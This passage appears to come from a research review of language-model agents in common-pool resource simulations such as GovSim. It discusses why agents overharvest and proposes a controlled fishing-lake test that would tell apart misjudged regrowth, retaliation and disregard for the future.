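| Willis and colleagues | Once, before the game | Yes | Number of cooperators |
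| Bhandary and colleagues | Every turn | In one test | Neighbours' truthfulness, in some conditions |

Only GovSim gives agents both the stock and a report of how much each player took. Yet its clearest failures came in the first month, before there was anything to report. In the energy experiment, the commons collapsed even though agents had no record of other players. Both results show that a commons can collapse without retaliation, but not how agents respond after another player overuses it. The 2026 experiments also used mostly small, inexpensive models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

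*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that agents can manage without a record of others' moves. It compares two prompts in GovSim without discussion, both given with the same information. The first had agents predict the others' next moves from their past ones. The second had them work out a division of labor from the current situation and their assigned roles. The total harvest was 207 with the first prompt and 400 with the second. Hiding the others' past moves did not significantly lower performance with the second prompt. However, that prompt also described the kinds of division agents should consider, which may account for much of the gain.

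A direct test would keep the remaining stock the same and vary the reason for its decline. Agents could face a lake with 40 tons of fish left after one of two invented months. In one, a single agent caught 40 tons and the other four caught 10 each. In the other, all five caught 10 tons each and a disease killed another 30 tons. The safe catch is 4 tons per agent in both cases, and half of the prompts would state this limit. The table shows what each explanation for overfishing predicts.

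| Explanation | After disease | After overfishing | After disease, limit stated | After overfishing, limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged regrowth | Too much | Too much | 4 tons | 4 tons |
| Retaliation | 4 tons | Too much | 4 tons | Too much |
| Disregard for the future | Too much | Too much | Too much | Too much |

Researchers could run a similar test on the programs from Willis and colleagues without calling a model again. Using the same program throughout, they could hold the stock fixed and vary the number of past cooperators, then hold that number fixed and vary the stock.
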